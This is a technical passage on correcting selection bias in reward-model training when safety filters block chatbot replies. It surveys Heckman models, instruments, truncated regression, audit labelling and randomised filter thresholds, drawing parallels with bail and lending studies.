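Φ₂ is the probability that two correlated standard normal variables both fall below the given values. The model sets the standard deviation σ to 1, because a thumbs-up contains no information about scale. If ρ is −0.5 and half of all users would approve of a reply, its observed approval is 46% at a pass rate of 90%, 33% at a pass rate of 50%, and 22% at a pass rate of 20%. For ratings from one to five, Stata's *heckoprobit* fits an ordered version of the model.

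A pairwise choice is also a yes-or-no outcome, with f replaced by the difference between two rewards. The normal curve replaces the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, so a 73% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.61 instead of 1. Two replies can be compared only if both pass the filter. If the unseen influences on them are independent, the bias in the estimated gap is the difference between their individual biases. The gap is therefore unbiased when both replies pass equally often. When an overdose reply is compared with a recipe reply, its reward is estimated 0.60 too low relative to the recipe's.

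If the unseen influence comes from the user, one selection equation can cover both replies, but their order matters. Suppose users with flagged accounts prefer the reply without a dose. The correlation ρ then has one sign when the reply with a dose comes first and the opposite sign when it comes second. In randomly ordered pairs these correlations cancel, so the estimated ρ is close to zero even if selection is strong. To avoid this, the developer could put the more detailed reply first in every pair, or let ρ depend on the replies.

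### Why the model needs an instrument

If the score a depends only on the prompt and reply, then so does λ, and a flexible reward model can learn f + ρσλ as if it were the reward. Any value of ρ then fits the average ratings equally well. With ratings on a continuous scale, the shape of the distribution around each average contains some information about ρ, but only if the errors are normal. Binary thumbs-up data have no such shape, so a fully flexible model can't identify ρ from them.

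An instrument solves this by changing λ while the text stays the same. Suppose a reply about overdoses passes 20% of the time under a strict setting and 50% under a looser one, with average ratings of 2.80 and 3.10. If the setting doesn't affect users' opinions, selection must explain the difference of 0.30. Since λ fell from 1.40 to 0.80, ρσ is 0.30/(0.80 − 1.40) = −0.5. The reward is therefore 2.80 + 0.5 × 1.40 = 3.50, the correct value. In Howe's simulations, the two-step correction removed almost all the bias with an instrument but left a large bias without one.

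Leaving a feature out of the outcome equation doesn't make it an instrument. If the feature affects ratings, the corrected estimates can be worse than ordinary regression on the passed outputs, according to work that Cook and colleagues cite.

The same problem arises when users choose whether to leave feedback. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, estimated a chatbot's quality by modelling how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond on each topic. Suppose 1,000 conversations on a topic produce 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Several explanations fit these counts exactly:

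| Share of good replies | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 33% | 3% | 3% |

In tests with simulated feedback on a public dataset, the versions of the model with little outside information missed the true average quality by 22 to 33 percentage points. A version with rough prior estimates of how often thumbs-up arrive, and of the ratio of the thumbs-down response rate to the thumbs-up response rate, missed by 4 to 13 points, while the plain average missed by 25 to 43. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that operators can read both quantities from their feedback logs. The second is harder to read from logs than they suggest, because every row of the table has two thumbs-down for each thumbs-up, while the ratio of response rates ranges from 1 to 8.

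### Candidate instruments for a safety filter

For each reply, the developer could choose the filter's threshold at random from two nearby values and record the choice. The choice would be unrelated to the user or the text. Howe lists similar sources of variation in machine learning, including deliberate exploration and the annotator or batch that produced a record. Random thresholds can also be safe if the second threshold is stricter than the usual one, because users then see nothing that the usual filter would have blocked, though they lose some useful replies.

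Even a random threshold can affect how users rate replies. If the developer assigns it by user, people with the strict setting see more block messages and may rate everything lower out of annoyance. Choosing it separately for each reply reduces this problem, though a block early in a conversation can still affect later ratings. If a second model rewrites blocked replies, the threshold also changes the text that users rate. The experiment is informative only about replies that score between the two thresholds, because those below both always pass and those above both never do.

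A developer who also records the filter's score may not need the Heckman model. When a reply's score falls between two equally likely thresholds, the reply has a one-half probability of passing, whatever the user's history. Inverse propensity weighting then gives an unbiased estimate without assuming normal errors. The Heckman model is more useful to an outside researcher who knows which threshold applied but not the score.

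Companies may stagger filter updates across regions or products, so the same reply passes in one place and not in another. Comparing users over the same week removes the effect of anything that happened to all of them. But updates often come with a new chatbot, a new interface or new rules for users, any of which can change ratings. The company may also base the order on who the users are, for example by starting with business customers.

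Comparing feedback before and after an update is riskier still, because news that leads a company to tighten a filter may also change users' opinions of replies on the subject that same week. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran Wikipedia text on 421 social issues through OpenAI's moderation classifier every two weeks, and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat it. They detected changes that the companies had not announced. GPT-4.1's refusals of content about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, amid concern over the war in Gaza. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion around when Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing the drugs. These were refusals, which users can rate, and the timing doesn't prove a connection.

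**Disagreement between guardrail products.** A guardrail is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. If two services run the same chatbot behind different guardrails, some replies will pass in only one of them. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three guardrails on 308,308 sentences from the web, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, but Meta's Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The products flag different harms. On sentences that four older filters had passed, 69% of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned representation and toxicity.

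This much disagreement could make a strong instrument, but the instrument's strength depends on the subject of the text and on which two products are compared. Among sentences that mentioned Central Americans and that an older filter had flagged, Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and MD-Judge 65.9%. Replacing Llama Guard with Qwen3Guard would change little for such text, while replacing it with MD-Judge would raise the share that passes from 4% to 34%. Disagreement provides no information about text that every product blocks.

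The choice of guardrail can also be related to feedback. A homework service for children might choose a strict guardrail, and children may rate replies differently from adults. A company could avoid this by assigning guardrails at random within a single service, provided that block messages and delays were the same for each.

The instrument has to be the guardrail assignment, not a guardrail's verdict on the text. A guardrail that reads only the prompt and reply always gives the same verdict on the same text, so the verdict doesn't vary once the model fully accounts for that text. If the reward model uses only a rough summary of the text, the verdict contains information about details the summary omits, which may directly affect ratings.

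For all three candidates, the developer can check replies that almost always pass, such as recipes. Their λ is close to zero under every setting, so selection can't change their average rating. If recipes get lower ratings under a strict threshold, a new filter or a different guardrail, the candidate affects feedback other than through selection. Passing this check doesn't prove that an instrument is valid, because a change might affect opinions only on sensitive subjects.

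### Several filters in sequence

A rating may reach the training set only after the prompt passes one classifier, the reply passes another, the user chooses to rate it and the conversation passes a later screening. Analysts can give each step its own selection equation. *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (Dolgikh and Potanin, 2026) cites evidence that replacing several selection rules with one can bias the results.

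Consider a filter followed by the user's decision to leave a rating, with unseen influences u₁ and u₂ that are independent of each other. The bias is then

σ × [ρ₁λ(a₁) + ρ₂λ(a₂)]

Suppose ρ₁ is −0.5 because users like some of what the filter blocks, ρ₂ is 0.3 because satisfied users respond more often, and σ is 1. One kind of reply passes the filter 90% of the time and is rated by 20% of the users who see it. Another passes 20% of the time and is rated by 90%. Both have an 18% propensity of being shown and rated, but the first kind's observed ratings are 0.32 too high on average and the second's are 0.64 too low. A model with one selection equation would use only the 18% and so apply the same correction to both.

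If the unseen influences are correlated, the simple sum no longer holds. In *Mixed-Process Models with cmp*, Roodman explains how to combine several equations with jointly normal errors, using simulation to calculate the multidimensional probabilities. Filters applied in sequence also leave gaps in the records. A prompt blocked by the first filter has no reply for the output filter to judge, so the output filter's equation applies only to prompts that passed the first filter.

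Ideally, each step has its own instrument, a variable that affects selection at that step but not the outcome. Researchers studying household spending have used the interviewer's age, education and gender, which may affect whether people answer a question without affecting what they spend. The size of a feedback button might be an instrument for chatbot ratings, unless a larger button also encourages careless clicks. The standard selection equation assumes that the chance of a response only rises or only falls with the unseen influence, so it has trouble when feedback comes from people who are either delighted or furious. Dolgikh and Potanin allow selection to depend on ranges of an unseen variable and discuss extensions to combinations of rules, which could fit more of these patterns.

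### Versions with trees and double machine learning

Recent methods relax the assumption that both equations are weighted sums of features. *Type 2 Tobit Sample Selection Models with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (O'Neill, 2025) replaces each weighted sum with the summed outputs of many small decision trees. A second version also replaces the joint normal distribution of the errors with a mixture of normal distributions. The method gives a range of plausible values for each prediction and for the strength of selection on unobservables.

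Trees usually take a table of features, so a developer would first have to summarise each reply as numbers. Anything the summary leaves out becomes part of the unseen influences. Trees also make an instrument more important, because a flexible outcome equation can approximate λ more easily than a linear one.

Double machine learning uses flexible models to estimate probabilities and average outcomes, then combines them in a formula that is insensitive to small errors in those estimates. Dolgikh and Potanin apply it to several selection equations at once. They compare cases with the same features and the same probability of passing each selection step, rather than calculating λ from a normal curve, and rely on instruments to vary those probabilities. Their example is the effect of a wife's education on the ratio of spouses' wages in Russia. A chatbot developer might use the method to estimate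 how much stating a dose changes a reply's rating.

A reward model has to score individual replies, so that average effect isn't enough. Extending the estimate from passed outputs to all outputs also requires two more assumptions. The effect has to be the same for passed outputs as for all outputs with the same features and probabilities, and every output must have some chance of passing. Dolgikh and Potanin illustrate the second condition with a wage study that includes teenagers too young to work legally. A filter that always blocks certain replies violates it too. The two-step method has also been useful elsewhere in machine learning. In *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) adapted it to rankings in which users never see the items below a cutoff.

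### Criticisms and replies

The oldest practical objection is collinearity, where two explanatory variables move together so closely that a regression can't separate their effects. Between pass rates of 20% and 80%, λ falls from 1.40 to 0.35 and stays within 0.08 of a linear function of a. Without an instrument, a developer has to estimate the effect of selection from that slight curvature. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, recommends checking for collinearity before choosing a method. Puhani prefers joint maximum likelihood if there is none, but finds ordinary regression on the selected cases among the most robust simple options when collinearity is severe. The equivalent for a reward model would be training on the passed outputs without a correction.

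This objection doesn't apply if the instrument is strong, because a strong instrument moves λ separately from the features of the reply. It still applies if the instrument is weak. For example, if changing the threshold raises a reply's pass rate only from 20% to 21%, λ changes by about 0.03, and random variation in the ratings will usually hide the effect.

Critics also object to the assumption of normal errors. O'Neill warns that even small departures from normality can bias the standard model. Cook and colleagues report that in simulations the Heckman estimator commonly performs surprisingly well with non-normal errors if the instrument is valid. Methods that drop the normality assumption usually need an instrument too, and without one, analysts generally can't test whether the errors are normal. Similarly, according to Stata's manual, it is difficult to take results seriously when they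 depend only on the assumed shape of the equations.

The estimates can also be unstable. The manual includes 150 simulated cases that follow the Heckman model exactly, yet the estimated ρ reaches 1, its highest possible value. Other random draws from the same process do not cause this problem. Howe fitted the model to published benchmark results, which are a selected sample because researchers choose which scores to report. The data had no instrument, and 8 of 13 fits reached a correlation of 1 or −1. A developer who gets an estimate of 1 or −1 has little reason to trust the correction.

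When no valid instrument exists, Cook and colleagues suggest assuming several values of ρ and seeing how the conclusions change. Applied to the observed averages of 3.40 for recipes and 2.80 for overdoses, with σ held at 1, this gives:

| Assumed ρ | Recipes | Overdoses | Overdoses minus recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.35 | 2.45 | −0.90 |
| 0 | 3.40 | 2.80 | −0.60 |
| −0.25 | 3.45 | 3.15 | −0.30 |
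| −0.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0.00 |
| −0.75 | 3.55 | 3.85 | 0.30 |

Overdose replies rank lower unless ρ is −0.5 or below, so the developer can ask whether selection that strong is plausible. Cook and colleagues warn against choosing the ρ with the highest likelihood here, because without an instrument the likelihood isn't a reliable guide to ρ.

The correction can also estimate the wrong quantity. Stata's manual recommends the Heckman model for predicting outcomes in the absence of selection, but usually recommends a two-part model for predicting actual responses. A two-part model separately estimates the probability that an output passes and the average rating of outputs that pass. A developer needs these two quantities if the filter will stay the same.

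Even a valid instrument is not enough for replies that the filter blocks at every setting. The model still has to extrapolate their rewards, and correcting for ρ only makes the ratings behind that extrapolation more accurate.

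## The case for truncated-regression estimators

The Heckman correction needs a record of each blocked output. Truncated regression needs only the remaining records, not a count of the deleted ones, provided that records were kept or deleted based on the outcome being modeled. It suits a training set from which someone removed every reply with a low reward, but it doesn't directly apply when a safety filter blocks outputs for harm and the developer wants to estimate user approval.

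### The truncated likelihood

Suppose a record enters the dataset only if its rating r falls in a survival set S, such as all ratings above zero. Otherwise the prompt, the reply and the rating all disappear. Let m be the average rating that users would give the reply, and suppose individual ratings follow a normal curve around m with a standard deviation of 1. The density of a surviving rating is then

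p(r | survived) = φ(r − m) / P(m)

where P(m) is the probability that a rating with mean m falls in S. Ordinary regression leaves out the division, and so treats the survivors as typical. If only positive ratings survive, P(m) is Φ(m), and the survivors' average is m + φ(m)/Φ(m).

| True mean rating | Share that survives | Average of the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 0.37 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.53 |
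| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 |

The cut raises every average and shrinks the differences between them. Replies with true means of −1 and 1 are 2 points apart, but their averages after the cut are only 0.76 apart. A developer who knows the rule can use the table to infer from an average of 0.80 that the true mean is 0. Maximising the truncated likelihood does this for all replies at once. In Heckman's terms, the errors in selection and outcome have a correlation of 1, so the developer doesn't need an instrument.

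### When the survival rule is known

Daskalakis, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression*, gave the first efficient algorithm for maximising this likelihood with many features. They assume that the mean is linear, m = w·v, where v is a list of k features of the prompt and reply, and w contains the unknown coefficients. The algorithm doesn't need a formula for S, only a way to check whether a record with a given rating would survive. Each step works as follows:

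1. Take a surviving record and predict its mean rating from the current coefficients.
2. Draw hypothetical ratings from the normal curve around that prediction until one falls in S.
3. Change the coefficients in proportion to (actual rating − hypothetical rating) × features.
4. If the coefficients have left a region where the likelihood is well behaved, move them to the nearest point inside it.

Suppose the developer starts from the uncorrected estimate of 0.80 in the example above. The hypothetical ratings that remain after the cut will average 1.17, while the actual ones average 0.80, so the steps lower the estimate. They stop lowering it at 0, where both averages are 0.80. The log likelihood is concave, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. In the version that Daskalakis and colleagues analysed, the hypothetical rating comes from a second record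 chosen at random, which doesn't change the average step.

The guarantee mainly assumes that ratings have a reasonable chance of surviving, such as 1%, on a weighted average across the records, and that the features vary in every direction, which rules out perfect collinearity. With k features and n surviving records, the error in the coefficients is then of order √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes about four times as many records. The constant factor in this error grows as survival becomes rarer, but more data will keep improving the estimate even if the rule deletes 99% of the records.

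The algorithm can handle a complicated survival set S, but resampling may then be slow. If a hypothetical rating has a 1% chance of surviving, the algorithm needs 100 draws on average to get one that survives. The chance can be far lower while the coefficients are still wrong. When S consists of a limited number of intervals, a faster method draws directly from the surviving part of the curve.

Daskalakis and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data with ten features, each with a true coefficient of 1. They kept a case only if its outcome was above 4 and its features predicted an outcome below 2. Ordinary least squares quickly settled on coefficients that were much too large, while the algorithm's error kept falling at the expected rate.

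### When the survival rule is unknown

An outside researcher may not know the rule that deletes ratings. A single unknown threshold is easy to estimate, because the lowest surviving rating approaches it as data accumulate. Gaps are harder to interpret. If no surviving rating falls between 2 and 3, the rule may delete such ratings, or users may rarely give them. The problem has no solution if the rule can be arbitrarily complicated.

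*Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2024) gives the first algorithm for linear regression with an unknown truncation rule. The rule can depend on the features and the outcome together. The algorithm requires normally distributed features, and its running time grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The paper cites a proof that a broad class of algorithms can't avoid this growth, even for some fairly simple rules. It also gives a much faster method of estimating a normal distribution when the rule keeps everything on one side of a flat boundary or inside a box.

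Learning a filter's rule only from outputs that passed is difficult because there are no examples of what the rule removes. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) showed that a reference sample can make up for the missing examples. The sample doesn't have to match the original data, but anything common in the original data must not be too rare in the sample. For example, half of the sample could come from the original distribution and half from an unrelated one.

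Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features*, found a way to build the reference sample from the truncated data. They first run ordinary least squares, which is biased but not too far from the truth, and use it to simulate ratings without truncation. Then they sort the surviving ratings and count how many simulated ones fall between each pair of neighbours. If 300 of 1,000 simulated ratings fall between 2 and 3 and no surviving rating does, the rule probably deletes that range. After estimating the rule, they run a version of the resampling algorithm, starting from the least-squares coefficients.

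This method runs in polynomial time and works with non-normal features as long as they don't have heavy tails. The developer must know the maximum number of intervals in S, and the errors in the outcome must still be normal. Not knowing the rule can also require many more records. The number needed is bounded by the number of features divided by the permitted error, raised to a power that grows roughly with one over the square of the survival rate, so halving the survival rate can quadruple the exponent.

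In simulations with ten features and a rule made of five intervals, the new method converged almost as fast as an algorithm given the true rule. When Kouridakis and colleagues gave that algorithm the wrong rule, its coefficients were biased, so a developer shouldn't guess a threshold.

### Training sets cut by a reward threshold

Developers often build training sets by rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as fine-tuning a model on the replies that a reward model scored highest. Many projects also discard everything below a fixed score and often publish the threshold, so the survival rule is known. For example, *CacheRL* (2026), a project on agents that use software tools, reports that GPT-5 scored 1,527 example solutions and the developers kept the 673 (44%) that scored at least 3 out of 5. That survival rate is far above the 1% in the theory.

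Whether there is selection bias to correct depends on how the scores arose. A reward model usually gives the same text the same score. If a second model learns to predict that score from the full text, whether a text passes the cutoff depends only on the second model's input, and ordinary training remains correct for the texts that pass if the second model is well specified. Truncated regression is useful when the score contains noise, as human ratings do, or when the developer predicts it from a summary of the text. A solution that usually scores 2 might then pass because it happened to receive a 3.

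The data may also have passed through filters other than the score cut. The solutions kept in *CacheRL* came from a set already limited to at most five tool calls per solution, so they averaged 1.5 calls, compared with 8.1 in the project's original training data. Training on them alone reduced the model's rate of tool use from 83% to 52%. Correcting for the score threshold wouldn't restore the longer solutions.

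Some selection rules use two scores. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on a research agent, describes keeping only records that scored above 0.6 on both coverage of the required content and citation precision. If the two scores are related, a researcher has to model both, because the citation cutoff also changes the average coverage of the records that remain.

*CuratorKIT* (2026) presents a toolkit for preparing training data. The toolkit keeps a preference pair only if the chosen reply scores above a threshold and the rejected reply scores below it. Suppose the same noisy scores decide which reply is chosen, and reply A clears the threshold 80% of the time and reply B 60%. The toolkit keeps a pair with A chosen 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the time and with B chosen 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of the time, so A is chosen in 73% of the pairs it keeps. With independent normal errors of equal size, A would be chosen in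 only 66% of all pairs. The threshold removes close contests, which makes the difference in reward look larger than it is.

Keeping the best of n replies requires a different likelihood, because the score to beat changes from prompt to prompt. If single scores have density g and cumulative distribution G, the best of n has density

n × g(r) × G(r)^(n−1)

The best of four scores drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 averages 1.03. If every prompt has the same spread of scores, keeping the best of four raises each prompt's average by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Adding a threshold affects prompts unequally. *RubricHub* (2026) describes keeping the best reply only if it passes a threshold and discarding the whole prompt if none does. With eight candidates, a prompt is kept 57% of the time if each candidate has a 10% chance of passing, but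 only 8% of the time if each has a 1% chance. The developer must therefore also divide the density by the probability that at least one candidate passes.

*RubricHub*'s candidates come from several models, which may have different strengths. Economists study a similar problem when workers choose their best-paid occupation and a survey records only what they earn there. *What Makes A Good Fisherman?* (2022) introduced a version in which each option has its own linear equation and the data include only the highest outcome. Zhou (2026), in *Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias in Polynomial Time*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for recovering all the equations without a record of which option produced that outcome. The algorithm requires normally distributed features and sufficiently different equations, so it would apply to prompts only as an approximation.

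A developer who saves the scores and texts of the discarded replies needs none of these corrections. They are mainly useful to people who receive a dataset after the cut, and they require graded scores. If a company keeps only conversations with a thumbs-up, each surviving record has a truncated likelihood of P(thumbs-up)/P(thumbs-up) = 1 whatever the true approval rate, so no amount of such data is enough to estimate that rate.

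### Why harm filters are different

A safety filter usually applies its threshold to a harm score, while the reward model predicts approval. Users may love or hate a reply that passes, so the surviving ratings can cover the whole scale. An algorithm that estimates the survival set from those ratings would then include every rating in the set and make no correction. The uncorrected estimate may still be biased, as in the earlier example of a filter that used account history, where both choices survived.

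The known-rule algorithm can use a safety filter as its check only if the filter's decision is a function of the outcome in the model. Developers can run any text through their own filter, but the algorithm keeps the text fixed and varies the rating. A harm filter makes the same decision on a painkiller reply whether the pharmacist would rate it 1 or 5. If the reply passes, every hypothetical rating survives on the first draw, P(m) equals 1, and the truncated likelihood becomes the ordinary one.

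Truncated regression is suitable when the outcome is the harm score itself. A researcher who has the replies that passed the filter and their harm scores could use it to estimate how harmful the chatbot's replies were before filtering. The researcher can sometimes use that estimate to estimate approval before filtering too. Suppose harm and approval each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before filtering, with a correlation of 0.5 because users like some of what the filter blocks. If the filter passes only replies with harm scores below 0, those replies average −0.80 on harm and −0.40 on approval.

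Among the surviving replies, a regression of approval on harm gives the correct line, approval = 0.5 × harm, because the filter removes replies based only on their harm scores. The truncated likelihood then gives an average harm of 0, so the line gives an average approval of 0. This calculation requires a harm score for every surviving reply and assumes that the line continues past the threshold, where nobody has rated any replies.

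### From linear models to neural reward models

The linear theory applies most directly to the last layer of a reward model, which computes a weighted sum of fixed features if the developer freezes the rest of the network. With 4,096 features, √(k/n) falls to 0.1 at about 410,000 surviving records, ignoring the constant. If the developer trains the whole network, the features change too, and the likelihood may have spurious local maxima. Daskalakis and colleagues extend their guarantee to neural networks, but only to a single-layer kind in which the truncation comes from an activation function that sets negative values to zero.

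In *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on larger networks that predict how long patients survive. They simulated survival times from four medical datasets, deleted records by a known rule based on those times, and compared predicted risks with the true ones. Uncorrected networks' error rose quickly as the rule deleted more records, and the truncated likelihood reduced it substantially. This is encouraging for graded rewards, but the researchers knew both the deletion rule and the baseline risk over time, and their proofs cover only the linear model.

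Zilberstein and colleagues show that when the baseline is unknown, the remaining data may not determine how much is missing. In their example, the dataset keeps only patients whose event occurs between times 0 and 1, and those times are evenly spread. This pattern could arise whether 10% or 90% of all patients had an event in that period. They also construct a case in which the data do determine the answer, but training can settle on a wrong one.

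For ratings, the corresponding unknown is how opinions vary around the mean. If only positive ratings remain and they average 0.80, the true mean could be 0 with a standard deviation of 1, or −1 with a standard deviation of 1.37. The filter would have removed 50% of the ratings in the first case and 77% in the second. Only the shape of the remaining ratings' distribution can distinguish the two cases, and the standard deviations of those ratings are close, at 0.60 and 0.66. Kouridakis and colleagues note that later work extended the known-rule method to an unknown standard deviation, but the errors still have to be normal. They leave logistic regression with an unknown rule, the closest case to Bradley-Terry training, for future work.

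Users also disagree more about some replies than others. If a controversial reply has a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, its positive ratings average 1.60. A model that assumes a standard deviation of 1 would estimate the reply's mean at 1.44. The same model would correctly estimate a mean of 0 for a reply with the same true mean and a standard deviation of 1. A chatbot trained on these estimates as rewards would learn to prefer controversial replies.

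## The case for labelling blocked outputs

If a filter always blocks a certain kind of output, the feedback contains no ratings of it, and any correction for the bias has to rely on an assumption about what those ratings would have been. The alternative is to collect ratings for some of the blocked outputs. The case for this is strongest when the reward model will have to score such outputs and they are safe enough for someone to read.

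### The same problem in courts and banks

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies how to evaluate algorithms on such data, where earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A second decision can also hide the outcome because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, the defendant may not pay the bail the judge sets. Similarly, a reply that passes the filter may not attract a rating.

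Lakkaraju and colleagues used a method called contraction to show that algorithms could do better than some judges. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the method relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random and on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of a similar 100. The researcher has an algorithm rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and removes the riskiest 20. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are known, so the researcher can compare them with those of the 70 the strict judge released.

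A company that randomly assigned users to a loose or a strict filter could also use contraction to evaluate a third filter. But contraction provides no outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, or for replies that even the loosest filter blocks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such cases make it unreasonable to assume positivity. It proposes using the experts' knowledge, for example by assuming a bad outcome when they consistently reject a case. That assumption works poorly for user feedback. If five filters all block a reply, it is probably harmful, but users might still have liked it.

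Lenders face the same problem when they try to infer how rejected applicants would have repaid, which they call reject inference. *Reject Inference and Sample Selection*, a textbook chapter on credit risk, presents a 1997 result by Hand and Henley that data on accepted applicants alone aren't enough to do this. A model can produce plausible default rates for rejected applicants that are badly wrong. The remedies are stronger assumptions or more data, such as credit-bureau records of rejected applicants who borrowed elsewhere. Those records cover other loans from other lenders, and 10% to 30% of rejected applicants have none.

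A lender can also approve some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications this way. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted normally. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the rate was also 39% among the people in the random sample whom Monedo would normally have accepted, then it was between 73% and 84% among those it would have rejected.

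The sample was expensive because about 1,300 of its 1,967 loans went bad, roughly 530 more than among the same number of normal loans. But without it, Monedo could have badly misjudged its models. In a simulation, when Kozodoi and colleagues tested a model only on accepted applicants, they estimated that about 1.4% of the loans it approved would go bad. The true figure was about 21%.

A bank has to lend money to find out whether a borrower will repay it, but a chatbot company can get feedback on a blocked reply more cheaply, by paying an annotator to label it without showing it to the user.

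### Annotators rate a random sample

An audit sample of blocked replies could work as follows:

1. The company stores the text of each blocked reply. If the filter blocked the prompt, the company runs the chatbot on it privately to produce a reply.
2. It selects replies at random and records each one's probability of selection.
3. It removes personal details and mixes the blocked replies with passed ones, so annotators don't know which are which.
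4. Annotators rate how well each reply answers the prompt and, separately, how harmful it is.

With inverse propensity weights, the sample estimates the average rating that annotators would give to everything the filter blocked, which may differ from the average rating users would have given.

The passed replies in the sample help to measure how annotators' ratings differ from users'. Suppose users rate passed replies 0.70 on average, and annotators rate the same replies 0.62 and the blocked ones 0.30. Adding the gap of 0.08 to 0.30 gives an estimate of 0.38 for users' average rating of blocked replies. This assumes that the gap is the same for blocked and passed replies. An annotator without medical training may find a painkiller dose reckless when a pharmacist would find it useful, so the gap could be much larger for blocked medical replies than for recipes. Recruiting pharmacists as annotators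 would help, although those who volunteer may differ from those who use the chatbot at work.

Annotators also can't correct a bias that comes from who the users are. In the earlier example of a filter that favoured clean accounts, annotators would see the same two texts whichever account the pair came from, so their choices couldn't reveal that most flagged users disagreed with users with clean accounts.

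Labour costs are moderate for ordinary subjects. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) estimates that its annotators earned $8 to $9 an hour, more than twice the minimum wage in Beijing. If three annotators each spend three minutes on each of 1,000 blocked replies, the work takes 150 hours and costs about $1,350 at $9 an hour. An approval rate estimated from 1,000 independent replies has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, however many replies the filter blocked. Specialists cost far more, and collecting enough labels to train a reward model would too.

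Using several annotators per reply matters because they often disagree. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier dataset from the same research group, reports that annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe but only 62% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful, where random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

The main risks of labelling blocked outputs are distress to annotators, leaks of dangerous text and loss of privacy for users. Some material is too dangerous or unlawful to generate, or to show even to annotators. A developer can give it a fixed low reward as a matter of policy instead of trying to estimate what users would think of it.

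### A new filter runs silently

Before a company turns on a stricter filter, it can run the filter in the background for a few weeks. The filter records which replies it would have blocked, but users still see and rate them. The company can then compare the ratings of these replies with the ratings of those the filter would have passed.

This design measures how actual users rate the outputs that the old filter passes and the new one would block. It works even if the new filter uses account history, because the flagged users give the ratings themselves. The company can also calculate the bias directly, by comparing a reward model trained on all the ratings with one trained only on ratings of outputs the new filter would pass.

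Running a second classifier takes extra compute, but the bigger drawback is the time needed to collect ratings, because few users leave them. If a chatbot writes 100,000 replies a week, the new filter would block 2% of them, and users rate 5% of the replies they see, the company gets 100 ratings a week for replies the filter would block. An approval rate based on 100 ratings has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

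Running the new filter silently risks exposing users to harmful replies that it could have stopped. This may be acceptable when the company is testing a minor change, but not when it is responding to a known danger. A silent filter also provides no data on replies that the old filter already blocks, so the company can't use it to learn what would happen if it loosened its rules. It also can't learn how users would react to the new block messages or rephrase their questions after seeing one.

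### Randomised thresholds for borderline outputs

The company can get users' ratings of replies that the current filter blocks only by releasing some of those replies. It can limit the danger by excluding high-risk subjects and randomly releasing only replies whose harm scores are just above the threshold.

A bank in Manila used this design in an experiment reported in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010). The bank scored applicants from 0 to 100, and its software rejected everyone below 31 and approved everyone above 59. It randomly approved applicants in between, with a 60% chance for scores from 31 to 45 and an 85% chance for scores from 46 to 59. Of the 2,158 applicants who met the basic requirements, 1,601 fell in the two randomised bands, and the software approved 1,272 of them. The bank eventually wrote off 7.4% of the loans in the study as losses. The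 experiment provided no repayment data on the 166 applicants who scored below 31.

Applied to a filter, the design identifies users' average feedback on replies within the randomised band. It provides no information about replies above the band, and neither do the random thresholds proposed earlier as instruments.

The randomisation has to happen as planned. The Manila researchers dropped one bank branch after audits revealed that an employee had altered the software's files to change who got loans. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes a South African lender whose software randomly selected some of 787 marginal applicants for approval after staff had rejected them. Another 705 applicants, whom staff considered clearly unfit to borrow, had no chance of approval. Staff lost money if loans went bad, and they made loans to only 53% of the applicants the software selected.

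An applicant with a 50% chance of an "approve" message therefore had just over a 25% chance of a loan, depending on the staff's private judgement. Analysing repayment as if the software had made the final decision would bring back selection on unobservables. A company that randomises its threshold would have the same problem if moderators or a second classifier could overrule a decision to release an output.

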